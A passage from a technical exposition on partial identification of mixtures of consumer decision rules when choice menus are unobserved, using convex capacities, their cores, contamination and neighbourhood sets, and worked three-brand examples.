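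Comparing probabilities over sets of menus and using a weak inequality both affect which distributions the definition admits. Epstein and Patel's 2026 article instead compares probabilities menu by menu and requires the distance to be strictly less than the radius, although their 2024 draft compares them over sets. The distribution (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) differs from the uniform one by 0.1 on every menu, so a menu-by-menu comparison with a radius of 0.1 would admit it. But it gives {M3, M4} only 0.3, while the formula requires at least 0.4. A strict inequality would also remove the boundary of the set, which a core always includes. *The Total Variation distance for comparing non-additive measures* (Nieto-Barba, Miranda and Montes, 2026) uses sets of menus and a weak inequality, and under that definition the capacity is convex and its core is exactly the neighbourhood.

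**Interval bounds.** The analyst sets a lower bound p_*(A) and an upper bound p^*(A) for the probability of each menu. The lower bounds must sum to less than one and the upper bounds to more than one. A collection then has at least the sum of its lower bounds. It also has at least whatever remains when every menu outside it is at its upper bound, so

ν_d(C) = max{p_*(C), 1 − p^*(𝒜∖C)}

The analyst can specify a set of probabilities without a focal distribution. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) gives an example with four elements, each with a probability between 1/5 and 1/3. Any three of them have a total probability of at least 2/3, because the fourth cannot exceed 1/3. This is more than 3/5, the sum of their lower bounds.

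The table gives the lower bounds for these specifications when the focal distribution is uniform. The interval bounds are 0.8 and 1.2 times the focal distribution, so each menu has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3.

| Specification | Any one menu | Any two menus | Any three menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ignorance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-contamination, ε = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neighbourhood, radius 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
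| Interval bounds, 0.8 and 1.2 times | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The last column is the smallest share of rule 1 people who find brand a. Subtracting it from one gives the largest possible probability of any single menu, which is 0.4 under contamination, 0.35 in the neighbourhood and 0.3 with the interval bounds. The contamination set allows a menu to be much more common than in the audit (0.4 instead of 0.25) but only slightly rarer (0.2), while the neighbourhood allows equal deviations in both directions. Neither set contains the other. The interval set lies inside both because its lower bounds are all at least as high as theirs.

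The first two specifications are belief functions. For contamination with ε = 0.2, the drawn set is a single menu with probability 0.8 and the whole of 𝒜 with probability 0.2. The neighbourhood is convex but fails the test for a belief function, since a collection of three menus has

m = 0.65 − 3(0.4) + 3(0.15) = −0.1

The interval bounds also fail, because m(𝒜) = −0.2. This is why Epstein and Patel work with convex capacities. Barseghyan and colleagues base their proof on random sets, which cover ignorance and contamination but not these two cases.

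**All averages of two distributions.** Suppose a second audit gives different results from the first. The analyst might allow both distributions, P¹ and P², and every average αP¹ + (1 − α)P² with α between 0 and 1. The smallest probability of a collection is then the smaller of the two estimates,

ν_d(C) = min{P¹(C), P²(C)}

The analyst can also combine specifications. If she weights one source at 80% and another at 20%, and trusts each only up to a small error, she can put a neighbourhood around each and average the two sets with those weights. Suppose the first source is uniform with a radius of 0.05, and the second gives M4 a probability of 0.7 with a radius of 0.1. The lower bound for M4 is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. The weights are fixed here, unlike α in the fifth specification, which can take any value.

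### Checking a new specification

Epstein and Patel's theorem, which turns the capacities into linear inequalities for Q, requires each Π_d to be the core of a convex capacity. Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, observed that the neighbourhoods statisticians usually used to describe approximate knowledge all have a convex structure. An analyst who constructs her own set has to check that it meets the theorem's requirement.

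The analyst first computes the smallest probability that Π_d gives to each collection of menus. This function is the only candidate for a convex capacity whose core is Π_d, because the core of a convex capacity determines the capacity. She then tests the convexity inequality for every pair of collections. Four menus give only 16 collections, so a computer can do this immediately.

Finally, the analyst checks that the core equals Π_d. Every member of Π_d satisfies the lower bounds and so belongs to the core, but the core may also contain other distributions. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) makes this point about sets of probabilities in general, and Nieto-Barba and colleagues add that different convex sets can have the same lower bounds.

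If the capacity ν is convex, the analyst can list the corners of its core. She puts the menus in some order and adds them to a collection one at a time. Each menu's probability is the amount by which ν rises when that menu is added. The probability distributions obtained from all possible orders are exactly the corners of the core. If Π_d is convex and contains all the corners, it equals the core.

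For the neighbourhood of radius 0.1, the order M1, M2, M3, M4 gives the bounds 0.15, 0.4, 0.65 and 1, and hence the corner (0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.35). This corner belongs to the neighbourhood because it differs from the uniform distribution by at most 0.1 on any collection of menus. The other orders only rearrange these four numbers, so the neighbourhood passes the test. The neighbourhood has 12 corners, while the contamination set has four, each a rearrangement of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4).

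Epstein and Patel state that all five of their specifications satisfy the condition, but an average of two distributions can fail it. Suppose one audit gives P¹ = (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) and the other gives the uniform distribution P².

| Collection | P¹ | P² | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {M1, M3} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {M1, M4} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Their union, {M1, M3, M4} | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
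| Their intersection, {M1} | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Convexity requires the last two values to sum to at least as much as the first two. It fails here because the last two sum to 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.9, while the first two sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Other pairs of distributions pass the convexity test but fail the second test. Suppose P¹ is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and P² is uniform. Taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each set of menus gives a convex capacity. Adding the menus in the order M2, M1, M3, M4 gives the corner (0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25) of the core. This corner is not a weighted average of P¹ and P², because every such average gives M2, M3 and M4 equal probabilities. The core is therefore larger than Π_d.

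The fifth specification works only when the two distributions differ on exactly two menus, as (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) and the uniform distribution do. Suppose the core is a line segment with two corners. We can turn an order that gives one corner into an order that gives the other by swapping neighbouring menus, one pair at a time. Each swap can shift probability only between the two swapped menus. One of these swaps must lead from one corner to the other, so the corners can differ only on the two menus it swaps.

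When a specification fails the condition, the inequalities in the theorem are still necessary, but they may admit mixtures that the analyst's assumptions exclude. The analyst can address this by enlarging the set. In the first example, she could replace the averages with interval bounds that let the probabilities of M1 and M2 vary between 0.25 and 0.35, and those of M3 and M4 between 0.15 and 0.25. This set meets the condition, but it also contains distributions that neither audit directly supports.

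### Where the sets come from

Epstein and Patel say that the sets Π_d are subjective. They compare this approach to a theory of decision-making by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a person holds a set of probabilities and judges each action by its lowest expected utility over that set.

One may object that two analysts with the same sales records can then report different identified sets. Worse, an analyst who wants a particular conclusion can look for an ε that produces it. Epstein and Patel essentially reply that the alternatives have their own problems. An analyst who uses a single distribution is often making an ad hoc assumption about menus, and one who assumes nothing may learn very little about Q, even when she has some information about menus. This is a good reason to consider the intermediate cases, but it does little to help her choose between an ε of 0.1 and one of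 0.3.

Sometimes the analyst's records determine the set of probabilities. If an audit accurately covered a random 80% of visits and she knows nothing about the rest, contamination with ε = 0.2 describes her information exactly. More often, she has to judge how far a flawed estimate could be from the truth.

*Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) separates the evidence from a person's caution in using it. In its model, a decision maker receives a set of probabilities, P, as objective information and acts on a subset, possibly all of P. Under some further axioms, this subset is (1 − ε){s(P)} + εP, where s(P) is a central point of P. If P contains every distribution over the four menus, s(P) is the uniform distribution and the formula gives the contamination set from the table. In this theory, ε measures a person's aversion to imprecise information, and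 an observer can infer it from how that person ranks bets. An analyst could question herself or a store manager in a similar way. Epstein and Patel mention an algorithm that uses a person's willingness to buy or sell for this purpose.

The data can also show that her choice is wrong. As the sets Π_d shrink, fewer mixtures remain, and there are fewer sales figures that any mixture could explain. In the three-brand example with ε = 0.2 and a uniform focal distribution, at least 20% of people who follow rule 1 face M3 and cannot buy a, so at most 80% of them buy it. People who follow rule 3 buy a at most 40% of the time, and those who follow rule 2 never do. If brand a had 90% of sales, no mixture could explain that share, and the specification would be wrong.

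Because the contamination sets are nested, she can also report results for a range of values of ε instead of defending one. A reader can then see how much doubt about the menus it would take to overturn a conclusion. This seems a better response to the objection than any argument for a particular value.

### Separate sets or one common distribution

Giving every rule the same set Π still allows the menu distribution to differ between rules. To impose a common distribution, the analyst has to require a single π in Π such that, for every a,

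λ(a) = Σ_A π(A) Σ_d Q(d) 1[d(A) = a]

An example from Epstein and Patel shows how much this requirement can add. Some people have the ordering abc and the others acb, so everyone ranks a first. The menus are the same four as before, and each alternative has a third of the sales. People buy b or c only when they face M3, where those with the ordering abc buy b and those with acb buy c.

With a common distribution, the sales of b and c are Q(abc)π(M3) and Q(acb)π(M3). Since the two brands sell equally well, the two orderings must be equally common, and π(M3) must be 2/3. The analyst learns the mixture exactly, even if she knew nothing about π at the start.

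If the menu distribution can differ between orderings, two thirds of the population could have the ordering abc and face M3 half the time, while the other third have acb and always face M3. Under complete ignorance, the share of abc can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3.

Now suppose she allows separate distributions but believes that both are close to one in which M3 has probability 2/3. If both lie within a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around that distribution, the probability of M3 is at most about 0.77 for either ordering. Each ordering then needs a share of at least 0.43 to account for a third of sales, so the share of abc lies between 0.43 and 0.57. In this example, knowing that the two distributions are identical narrows the range for the share more than knowing each of them to within 0.1.

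Requiring the same π for every rule, however, makes the problem harder to compute. With separate sets, the analyst can treat each product Q(d)π_d(A), the share of the population that uses rule d and faces menu A, as one unknown, and all her conditions are linear in these unknowns and Q. The requirement adds the condition that, for each menu, the ratio of this product to Q(d) is the same across rules, which is not linear.

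Applied researchers have used both assumptions. For a common distribution, Epstein and Patel cite studies including one by Steven Tenn and John Yun on variation in retail distribution, where menus differ because shops stock different products. For menus that depend on preferences, they cite Michelle Goeree's 2008 study of advertising and limited information in the US personal computer industry, where a buyer's menu consists of the computers she knows about.

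## Deriving the inequalities that define the set of mixtures

Once the analyst has chosen the sets Π_d, she can check a mixture Q by looking for menu distributions, one from each set, that make the accounting equation hold. In the three-brand example this means searching over twelve menu probabilities, and she would have to repeat the search for every mixture. A theorem of Epstein and Patel removes the menu distributions from the problem. If each Π_d is the core of a convex capacity ν_d, then Q rationalizes λ exactly when

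λ(K) ≥ Σ_d Q(d) ν_d({A : d(A) ∈ K}) for every set K of alternatives

The left side is the share of the population that buys something in K. On the right, {A : d(A) ∈ K} is the collection of menus from which rule d picks something in K, and ν_d gives the smallest probability this collection can have. The right side is therefore the smallest share of the population that could buy something in K if the mixture were Q.

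Suppose the analyst uses contamination with ε = 0.2 around the uniform audit. Each menu then has a probability of at least 0.2, and any three together have a probability of at least 0.6. Rule 1 picks b from M3 and a from the other three menus, so at least 60% of the people who use it buy a and at least 20% buy b. The table gives these minimum shares for each rule, then the minimum sales that two different mixtures imply.

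| K | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Minimum if Q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Minimum if Q = (0.9, 0, 0.1) | λ(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| {b} | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| {c} | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| {a, c} | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.7 |
| {b, c} | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

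The mixture (0.9, 0, 0.1) fitted the data when one third of the population could not find brand a, but here it violates the inequality for {a, b}. Everyone who follows rule 1 buys a or b, which accounts for 90% of sales. At least a fifth of the people who follow rule 3 face {a, b} and buy a, which adds another 2%. The mixture therefore requires a and b to have at least 92% of sales, but they have only 90%. The mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) satisfies all six inequalities, two of them with equality, so by the theorem suitable menu distributions exist for it. The analyst does not need to find them.

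The inequality always holds when K is empty or equal to X, so n alternatives give 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities to check, however many menus there are. Each is linear in Q, so together with the requirement that the shares be non-negative and sum to one, they define a polytope.

### From menus to purchases

The proof first converts ν_d, which is defined on collections of menus, into a capacity on sets of alternatives, β_d(K) = ν_d({A : d(A) ∈ K}). The rule columns of the table list its values. β_d is convex because ν_d is. The collection of menus that lead to a purchase in K ∪ L is the union of the collections for K and for L, and the collection for K ∩ L is their intersection. So the convexity inequality for β_d at K and L is the inequality for ν_d at those two collections of menus.

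Each menu distribution π_d also produces a purchase distribution p_d, where p_d(a) is the probability under π_d of a menu from which rule d picks a. As π_d varies over the core of ν_d, the resulting p_d are exactly the distributions in the core of β_d. One half of this claim, that every such p_d lies in the core of β_d, is immediate. Since π_d gives each collection of menus at least its lower bound, p_d gives each K at least β_d(K).

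For the other half, we need a menu distribution that produces each member of the core of β_d, and it is enough to find one for each corner. Each corner of a convex capacity's core comes from adding the elements in some order and giving each one a probability equal to the amount by which it raises the capacity. For rule 3 and the order c, b, a, β_3 rises from 0 to 0.6 when c is added, stays there when b is added, and rises to 1 when a is added, so the corner gives probability 0.6 to c, 0 to b and 0.4 to a.

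We now add the menus in a matching order, starting with M2, M3 and M4, from which rule 3 picks c, and ending with M1, from which it picks a. The capacity ν_3 reaches 0.6 after the first three menus and 1 after the last, so the corner of its core given by this order produces the purchases we wanted. The same construction works for every rule and every order. Any other member of the core of β_d is a weighted average of corners, and the same weighted average of the corresponding menu distributions produces it.

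Epstein and Patel prove this step with a related fact. For a convex capacity and any chain of sets in which each contains the one before, a single distribution in the core attains all the lower bounds in the chain. *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs* (2021) uses a 1971 theorem of Lloyd Shapley to show that the converse also holds, at least for closed and convex sets of distributions. This gives the analyst another way to check a specification. The set of averages of the audits (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which failed the convexity test earlier, fails this check too. Only the second audit gives {M1} its lowest probability and only the first gives {M1, M3, M4} its lowest, so no single distribution in the set attains both bounds.

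### The core of an average

The accounting equation is now λ(a) = Σ_d Q(d) p_d(a), where each p_d belongs to the core of β_d. Thus Q rationalizes λ if λ is a Q-weighted average of distributions, one from each core. The inequalities in the theorem instead require λ to belong to the core of a single averaged capacity, β = Σ_d Q(d) β_d. The two conditions are equivalent because the core of an average of convex capacities is the average of their cores. Epstein and Patel call this property mixture-linearity and base their proof on it.

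An average of members of the individual cores satisfies the averaged bounds. Conversely, any point that satisfies the averaged bounds is such an average, which again follows from the corners. The capacity β is convex because it is an average of convex capacities. If we add the alternatives in some order, β rises at each step by the average of the amounts by which the β_d rise. So each corner of the core of β is the average of the individual cores' corners for the same order.

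Suppose λ belongs to the core of β. Then it is a weighted average of that core's corners. For each rule d, let p_d be the average of the corresponding corners of the core of β_d, with the same weights. Then p_d belongs to the core of β_d, and averaging the p_d with weights Q gives λ, which completes the proof.

With Q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the corner for the order c, b, a matches the observed sales. The averaged bound is 0.10 for {c} and 0.40 for {b, c}, so c gets 10%, b gets 30% and a gets the remaining 60%. The individual corners for this order describe what each group buys. People who follow rule 1 buy brand a 80% of the time and brand b 20%, those who follow rule 2 buy b 80% and c 20%, and those who follow rule 3 buy c 60% and a 40%. Brand a's total share is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.6.

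### Without convexity

If Q rationalizes λ, the inequalities hold whatever the shape of the sets Π_d. Let ν_d(C) be the smallest probability that any distribution in Π_d assigns to a collection C of menus. For each rule d, the true π_d assigns the menus from which d chooses an element of K at least the probability that ν_d assigns them. The average of the true probabilities over rules is λ(K), so λ(K) is at least the average of the lower bounds. An analyst who finds a violated inequality can therefore reject the mixture without checking whether the sets Π_d are convex.

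Choice frequencies can satisfy the inequalities without coming from a mixture when Π_d is smaller than the core. Suppose the only menus are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, and everyone picks a from the first, b from the second and c from the third. One audit gives these menus probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, another gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the analyst allows every weighted average of the two. Then b and c must have equal sales shares, so shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for a, b and c are impossible, even though they satisfy all the inequalities.

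It can also fail when every set is a core, if one of the capacities is not convex. Suppose there are four alternatives, a, b, c and e. Half the population uses a rule that can lead to any of them, and the analyst knows only that at least half of these people buy a or b and at least half buy a or c. The other half of the population buys b or c in unknown proportions. Adding the two facts about the first group shows that it buys a at least as often as e. The second group buys neither a nor e, so the population as a whole also buys a at least as often as e.

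The inequalities do not imply this restriction. They require sales of at least 25% for {a, b}, 25% for {a, c}, 50% for {b, c} and 75% for {a, b, c}, and nothing further for the other sets. All of these inequalities hold when a sells nothing, b and c have 37.5% each and e has 25%, so the core of the averaged capacity is larger than the average of the two cores.

In the three-brand example, however, the inequalities give the exact answer for any closed convex Π_d, even one that fails the convexity test. Each of the three rules has only two possible purchases, so its purchase distribution depends on a single number. A closed convex Π_d restricts that number to an interval, and lower bounds on the probabilities of the two purchases determine that interval.

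Epstein and Patel remark in their 2024 draft that the averaging step needs only mixture-linearity. They cite work on cooperative games by Francis Bloch and Geoffroy de Clippel, who find this property in other classes of capacities. Epstein and Patel leave open whether any of these classes would be useful for describing menus.

### Strassen's theorem and what is new

Averaging arguments of this kind go back to *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (Strassen, 1965), the source of two well-known theorems. One concerns the existence of a joint distribution with given marginals. The other, on disintegration, gives conditions for splitting an average into its parts, as the analyst must do with λ. *Around Strassen's theorems* (Kusraev and Kutateladze, 2025) extends both.

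Schrott and Toneian (2023), in *On Strassen's Theorem for support functions*, restate the disintegration theorem in terms of upper bounds and note that with finitely many parts it is an instance of a standard rule for sums of convex functions. In the analyst's problem, with the signs reversed to give lower bounds, it works as follows. Assign a number f(a) to each alternative. For each rule, find the lowest average of f that any allowed purchase distribution gives. If the sets of purchase distributions are closed and convex, Q rationalizes λ exactly when, for every choice of f,

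Σ_a λ(a) f(a) ≥ Σ_d Q(d) × (the lowest average of f for rule d)

Taking f equal to 1 on K and 0 elsewhere gives the inequality for K. Other choices of f can rule out proposed sales that satisfy the inequalities for every K. In the four-alternative example, if f is 2 for a, 1 for b and c, and 0 for e, its lowest average is 1 in both groups, but the proposed sales give only 0.75. In the example with the two audits, if f is 0 for a, 1 for b and −1 for c, its lowest average is 0, but the proposed sales give −0.2. When the capacities are convex, the analyst needs to check only the sets K.

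Epstein and Patel say that, when all the sets are finite, their result is essentially equivalent to another theorem in Strassen's paper, Theorem 4. They contribute a much shorter proof and apply the result to unobserved menus, including cases where the analyst has some information about them.

Galichon and Henry (2011) had also used cores, in *Set Identification in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, to study games in which the analyst does not know how players settle on one of several equilibria. A parameter value is consistent with the data if the observed distribution of outcomes lies in the core of a capacity that depends on the parameter. Epstein and Patel credit them with first showing that convex capacities are useful for describing identified sets, but add that Galichon and Henry do not use mixture-linearity. In Wang's setting, where the analyst observes the menus, the data instead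 determine the capacity, and its core is the set of mixtures that fit the data.

Galichon and Henry also introduced the core-determining class, a smaller collection of sets whose inequalities imply all the others. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, gives the example of a four-player game in which 26 inequalities are enough to replace 512. According to *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024), if the list of possible sets of outcomes does not depend on the model's parameters, neither does the smallest such class.

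### Complete ignorance and random sets

Under complete ignorance, the theorem becomes much simpler. Let C_d be the set of everything that rule d picks from some menu in 𝒜. Since ν_d is 0 for every collection except 𝒜 itself, β_d(K) is 1 if K contains all of C_d and 0 otherwise. The inequalities are then

λ(K) ≥ Q({d : C_d ⊆ K}) for every set K of alternatives

The right side is the share of people who would buy something in K whatever menu they faced. In the three-brand example, people who follow rule 1 always buy a or b, so they can make up at most 90% of the population.

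The inequality also explains why more mixtures fit in the earlier example when the menu {a} was allowed. Adding that menu raises the limit on the share of people who rank b first from λ(b) to λ(a) + λ(b).

The same calculation applies to people who do not maximize anything. Epstein and Patel consider shoppers who look at alternatives one by one and take the first whose value reaches their threshold, or the last one they see if none does. The analyst observes neither the thresholds nor the order. Here the order takes the place of the menu, and each threshold is a decision rule. Suppose three products have values of 1, 2 and 3 and market shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. People with a threshold of 3 always buy the best product, so they make up at most 50% of shoppers. People with a threshold of 2 or 3 never buy the worst product, so together they make up at most 80%.

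Barseghyan and colleagues prove the complete-ignorance result in a different way, for people who maximize preferences. The things a randomly drawn person might buy form a random set, which equals C_d with probability Q(d). Her purchase is one element of that set. A 1983 theorem by Zvi Artstein describes which distributions can arise from choosing one element of a random set. In one of the two forms that Molinari gives, the condition is the inequality above, which requires that for every K, the probability that the purchase is in K is at least the probability that the random set lies inside K.

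For a finite population, the theorem is a matching result. Suppose 100 people bought 100 items, and the analyst wants to match each person with an item that person might have bought. By Hall's marriage theorem, she can do this if, for every set K of products, the number of items sold from K is at least the number of people who would buy only from K. She then assigns each person a menu from which that person would pick the matched item.

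Random sets also cover some cases where the analyst has more information, such as one mentioned by Barseghyan and colleagues in which the analyst knows an upper limit on the share of people with a single option. But random sets produce only belief functions, and an average of belief functions is another belief function. A random-set proof therefore cannot cover convex capacities outside that class, such as the one for the neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around the uniform audit.

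This limitation matters only if it carries over from menus to purchases. With the same neighbourhood, at least 65% of the people who follow rule 1 buy a and at least 15% buy b. A random set that equals {a} with probability 0.65, {b} with probability 0.15 and {a, b} with probability 0.2 reproduces these bounds. But if a rule picks a different alternative from each of the four menus, β_d has the same values as ν_d, so β_d is not a belief function either and the analyst needs the more general theorem.

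### Why more than one mixture fits

The identified set can contain many mixtures even when the analyst knows the menu distribution exactly. If each Π_d contains a single distribution, its capacity is additive, so the inequalities for K and its complement combine into an equation. With n alternatives there are only n independent equations, including the requirement that the shares sum to one, and there may be many more rules than equations.

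For example, suppose the four menus are equally common for everyone, so that people get their first choice three quarters of the time and their second choice otherwise. If only rules 1, 2 and 3 exist, the sales figures determine their shares, about 77%, 14% and 9%. But if the analyst allows all six orderings, a population in which 30% have the ordering abc, 40% have acb and 30% have bac fits equally well. Brand a gets 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, brand b gets 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.3, and c gets the remaining 0.1. The share of rule 1 has fallen from 77% to 30%, although her assumptions about menus are the same.

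Uncertainty about the menu distributions can also leave more than one possible mixture. With the three rules alone, each choice of menu distributions near the audit determines one mixture. If the favourite is missing for 20% of the people who follow rules 1 and 2 and for 40% of those who follow rule 3, instead of 25% of everyone, the shares become 70%, 20% and 10%. The identified set contains the mixtures for all the menu distributions that the analyst allows.

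The mixtures that fit form a convex set because any average of two of them also fits. In the average population, the people who use rule d come from both original populations, so their menu distribution is an average of two members of Π_d. That average is also in Π_d because Π_d is convex. This argument depends on letting each rule have its own menu distribution, because the average may weight the two original distributions differently for different rules.

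The two causes need different remedies. A reliable record of menus would reduce the uncertainty about the distributions but would not add equations. To deal with the shortage of equations, the analyst has to observe choices in more than one setting or rule out some decision rules. A larger sample does neither. Molinari points out that more observations make estimates more precise, but an identification problem remains until a researcher collects a different and better type of data.

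The analyst can recover the distribution over rules without knowing the menu distributions if different rules never lead to the same purchase. Epstein and Patel note in their 2024 draft that Q(d) then equals λ(C_d), whatever the analyst assumes about menus. If one group of diners always picks a meat dish and another always picks a vegetarian one, the first group's share of diners equals the meat dishes' share of sales.

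### The cost of assuming little

The complete-ignorance inequalities limit only the share of people who cannot buy outside K, so they put no limit on the share of a rule that could lead to any alternative. In the three-brand example, rule 1 could have a share of 90%, as in the population that often cannot find brand a, or a share of zero, as in the population where the people using rule 3 never find c.

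The data also lose almost all their power to reject the model, since nearly any sales figures fit some mixture, and in the three-brand example all of them do. Epstein and Patel show that contamination restores some of this power, because λ must then be a weighted average of two parts. The first part, with weight 1 − ε, must be consistent with the focal menu distributions, while the second, with weight ε, need not be.

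An analyst who doesn't know the menus can infer less as the number of alternatives grows. Suppose there are ten brands, the rules are preference orderings, and any menu of at least two brands is possible. A person might then buy any brand except the one she ranks last. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the analyst needs to check only sets with fewer members than the smallest menu, which here means single brands. The analyst can conclude only that the share of people who rank a brand last is at most one minus its share of sales. If a brand has 30% of sales, up to 70% of people might like it least.

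The inequalities are much more informative under the stronger assumption that every menu contains at least nine of the ten brands. Each person then buys one of her two favourites, so if 30% of people buy a brand, at least 30% must rank it first or second. The sets K to check now include every group of up to eight brands.

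## Computing the set: three worked examples

The three-brand example is small enough to solve by hand. Sales are λ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and under each of the three rules, people buy their favourite if it is on the menu and their second choice otherwise. How much the analyst learns about the mixture depends on what she assumes about the four menus. It is easiest to start with the strongest assumption and then weaken it.

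### Three brands, from known menus to complete ignorance

Suppose everybody faces the four menus equally often, whatever rule they use. Each rule's favourite is then missing a quarter of the time, and multiplying the accounting equation by four gives

3Q(1) + Q(3) = 2.4

Q(1) + 3Q(2) = 1.2

Q(2) + 3Q(3) = 0.4

The only solution is Q = (27/35, 5/35, 3/35), or about 77%, 14% and 9%. Rule 1's share is larger than brand a's 60% share of sales because a quarter of the people who follow the rule could not find brand a and bought b.

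Now suppose the analyst trusts the uniform distribution only up to contamination with ε = 0.2. The theorem gives one inequality for each set of brands:

{a}: 0.6Q(1) + 0.2Q(3) ≤ 0.6

{b}: 0.2Q(1) + 0.6Q(2) ≤ 0.3

{c}: 0.2Q(2) + 0.6Q(3) ≤ 0.1

{a, b}: Q(1) + 0.6Q(2) + 0.2Q(3) ≤ 0.9

{a, c}: 0.6Q(1) + 0.2Q(2) + Q(3) ≤ 0.7

{b, c}: 0.2Q(1) + Q(2) + 0.6Q(3) ≤ 0.4

The analyst finds the largest and smallest possible shares of rule 1 by maximizing and then minimizing Q(1), subject to these six lines and the requirement that the shares be non-negative and sum to one.

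The line for {a, b} determines the maximum share of rule 1. Because the shares sum to one, this line is equivalent to 0.4Q(2) + 0.8Q(3) ≥ 0.1. At most 40% of the people who follow rule 2 and 80% of those who follow rule 3 can end up with c, and these two groups must account for all of c's sales. The two groups are smallest in total when everyone in them follows rule 3, and they then make up 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of the population. Rule 1 can therefore have at most 87.5%, and the mixture (0.875, 0, 0.125) satisfies the other five lines.

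The lines for {b, c} and {c} determine the minimum weight on rule 1. The first is equivalent to 0.8Q(2) + 0.4Q(3) ≤ 0.2. Adding the second gives Q(2) + Q(3) ≤ 0.3, so rule 1 has a weight of at least 70%. The mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) reaches this bound.

The whole identified set is a quadrilateral with these corners:

| Corner (Q(1), Q(2), Q(3)) | Constraints that meet there |
|---|---|
| (0.875, 0, 0.125) | {a, b}; Q(2) ≥ 0 |
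| (0.833, 0, 0.167) | {c}; Q(2) ≥ 0 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | {c}; {b, c} |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | {a, b}; {b, c}; {b}; Q(3) ≥ 0 |

Rule 2 therefore has between 0 and 25% of the population, and rule 3 between 0 and about 17%.

Under complete ignorance, only three inequalities restrict Q, namely Q(1) ≤ 0.9, Q(2) ≤ 0.4 and Q(3) ≤ 0.7. The minimum for rule 1 is zero, because rules 2 and 3 can make up the whole population without exceeding their limits.

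Repeating the calculation for other values of ε shows how the conclusion about rule 1 weakens:

| ε | Smallest share of rule 1 | Largest share of rule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 0.1 | 0.736 | 0.851 |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.886 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 |

Most of the population follows rule 1 as long as ε is below about 0.58, so an analyst who claims only that rule 1 has a majority can tolerate a lot of doubt about the audit. The upper end of the range for rule 1's share hardly moves once ε passes 0.2, because c's sales limit that share to 90% whatever the menus are.

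The sets also differ much more than the range for one rule shows. If we draw all mixtures of the three rules as points in a triangle, the identified set fills 54% of the triangle under complete ignorance and 2.7% when ε = 0.2.

### Requiring one menu distribution for everybody

The mixture (0, 0.4, 0.6) satisfies the complete-ignorance inequalities, with rule 2 exactly at its limit. But it fails if the menu distribution must be the same for all rules, because rules 2 and 3 require different ones.

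Yet the range for rule 1 is still 0 to 0.9. The stock-out population (0.9, 0, 0.1), which gives the upper end, already had a common distribution. The population (0, 0.3, 0.7), which gives the lower end, fits if everybody faces {a, b} with probability 6/7 and the full set otherwise. Those who follow rule 2 then always buy b, and those who follow rule 3 buy a six times out of seven, which gives a its 60%. If nobody follows rule 1, the share of rule 2 can range from 0.3 to 0.4 with separate distributions, but only from 0.3 to 1/3 with a common one.

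Requiring a common distribution also changes the shape of the set, because a mixture halfway between two that fit may not fit. The mixture (0.6, 0.4, 0) fits if {a, c} has probability 1/4 and the full set 3/4, and (0, 1/3, 2/3) fits if {a, b} has probability 0.9 and {a, c} has 0.1. Halfway between them is (0.3, 0.367, 0.333), which does not fit. About 37% of this population ranks b first but b has 30% of sales, so at least 18% of the rule 2 people must face {a, c}. Similarly, 30% rank a first but a has 60% of sales, so at least 90% of the rule 3 people must face {a, b}. No single distribution can meet both requirements, because the two probabilities would sum to more than 1.

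The identified set is therefore not convex, so no list of linear inequalities can describe it. An analyst who assumes a common distribution can still use the theorem's inequalities to reject mixtures, but some mixtures that satisfy them will be inconsistent with her assumption.

### Shoppers who take the first thing that is good enough

For Epstein and Patel's satisficing shoppers, the search order serves as the menu. The three products again have values 1, 2 and 3 and market shares λ = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the possible thresholds are also 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the value of the product each shopper chooses.

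| Order of search | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the analyst knows nothing about the order of search, at most 80% of shoppers have threshold 2 or 3, so at least 20% have the lowest threshold. It is possible that all shoppers have the lowest threshold, because everybody might take the first product they see, with half of them happening to see the best one first.

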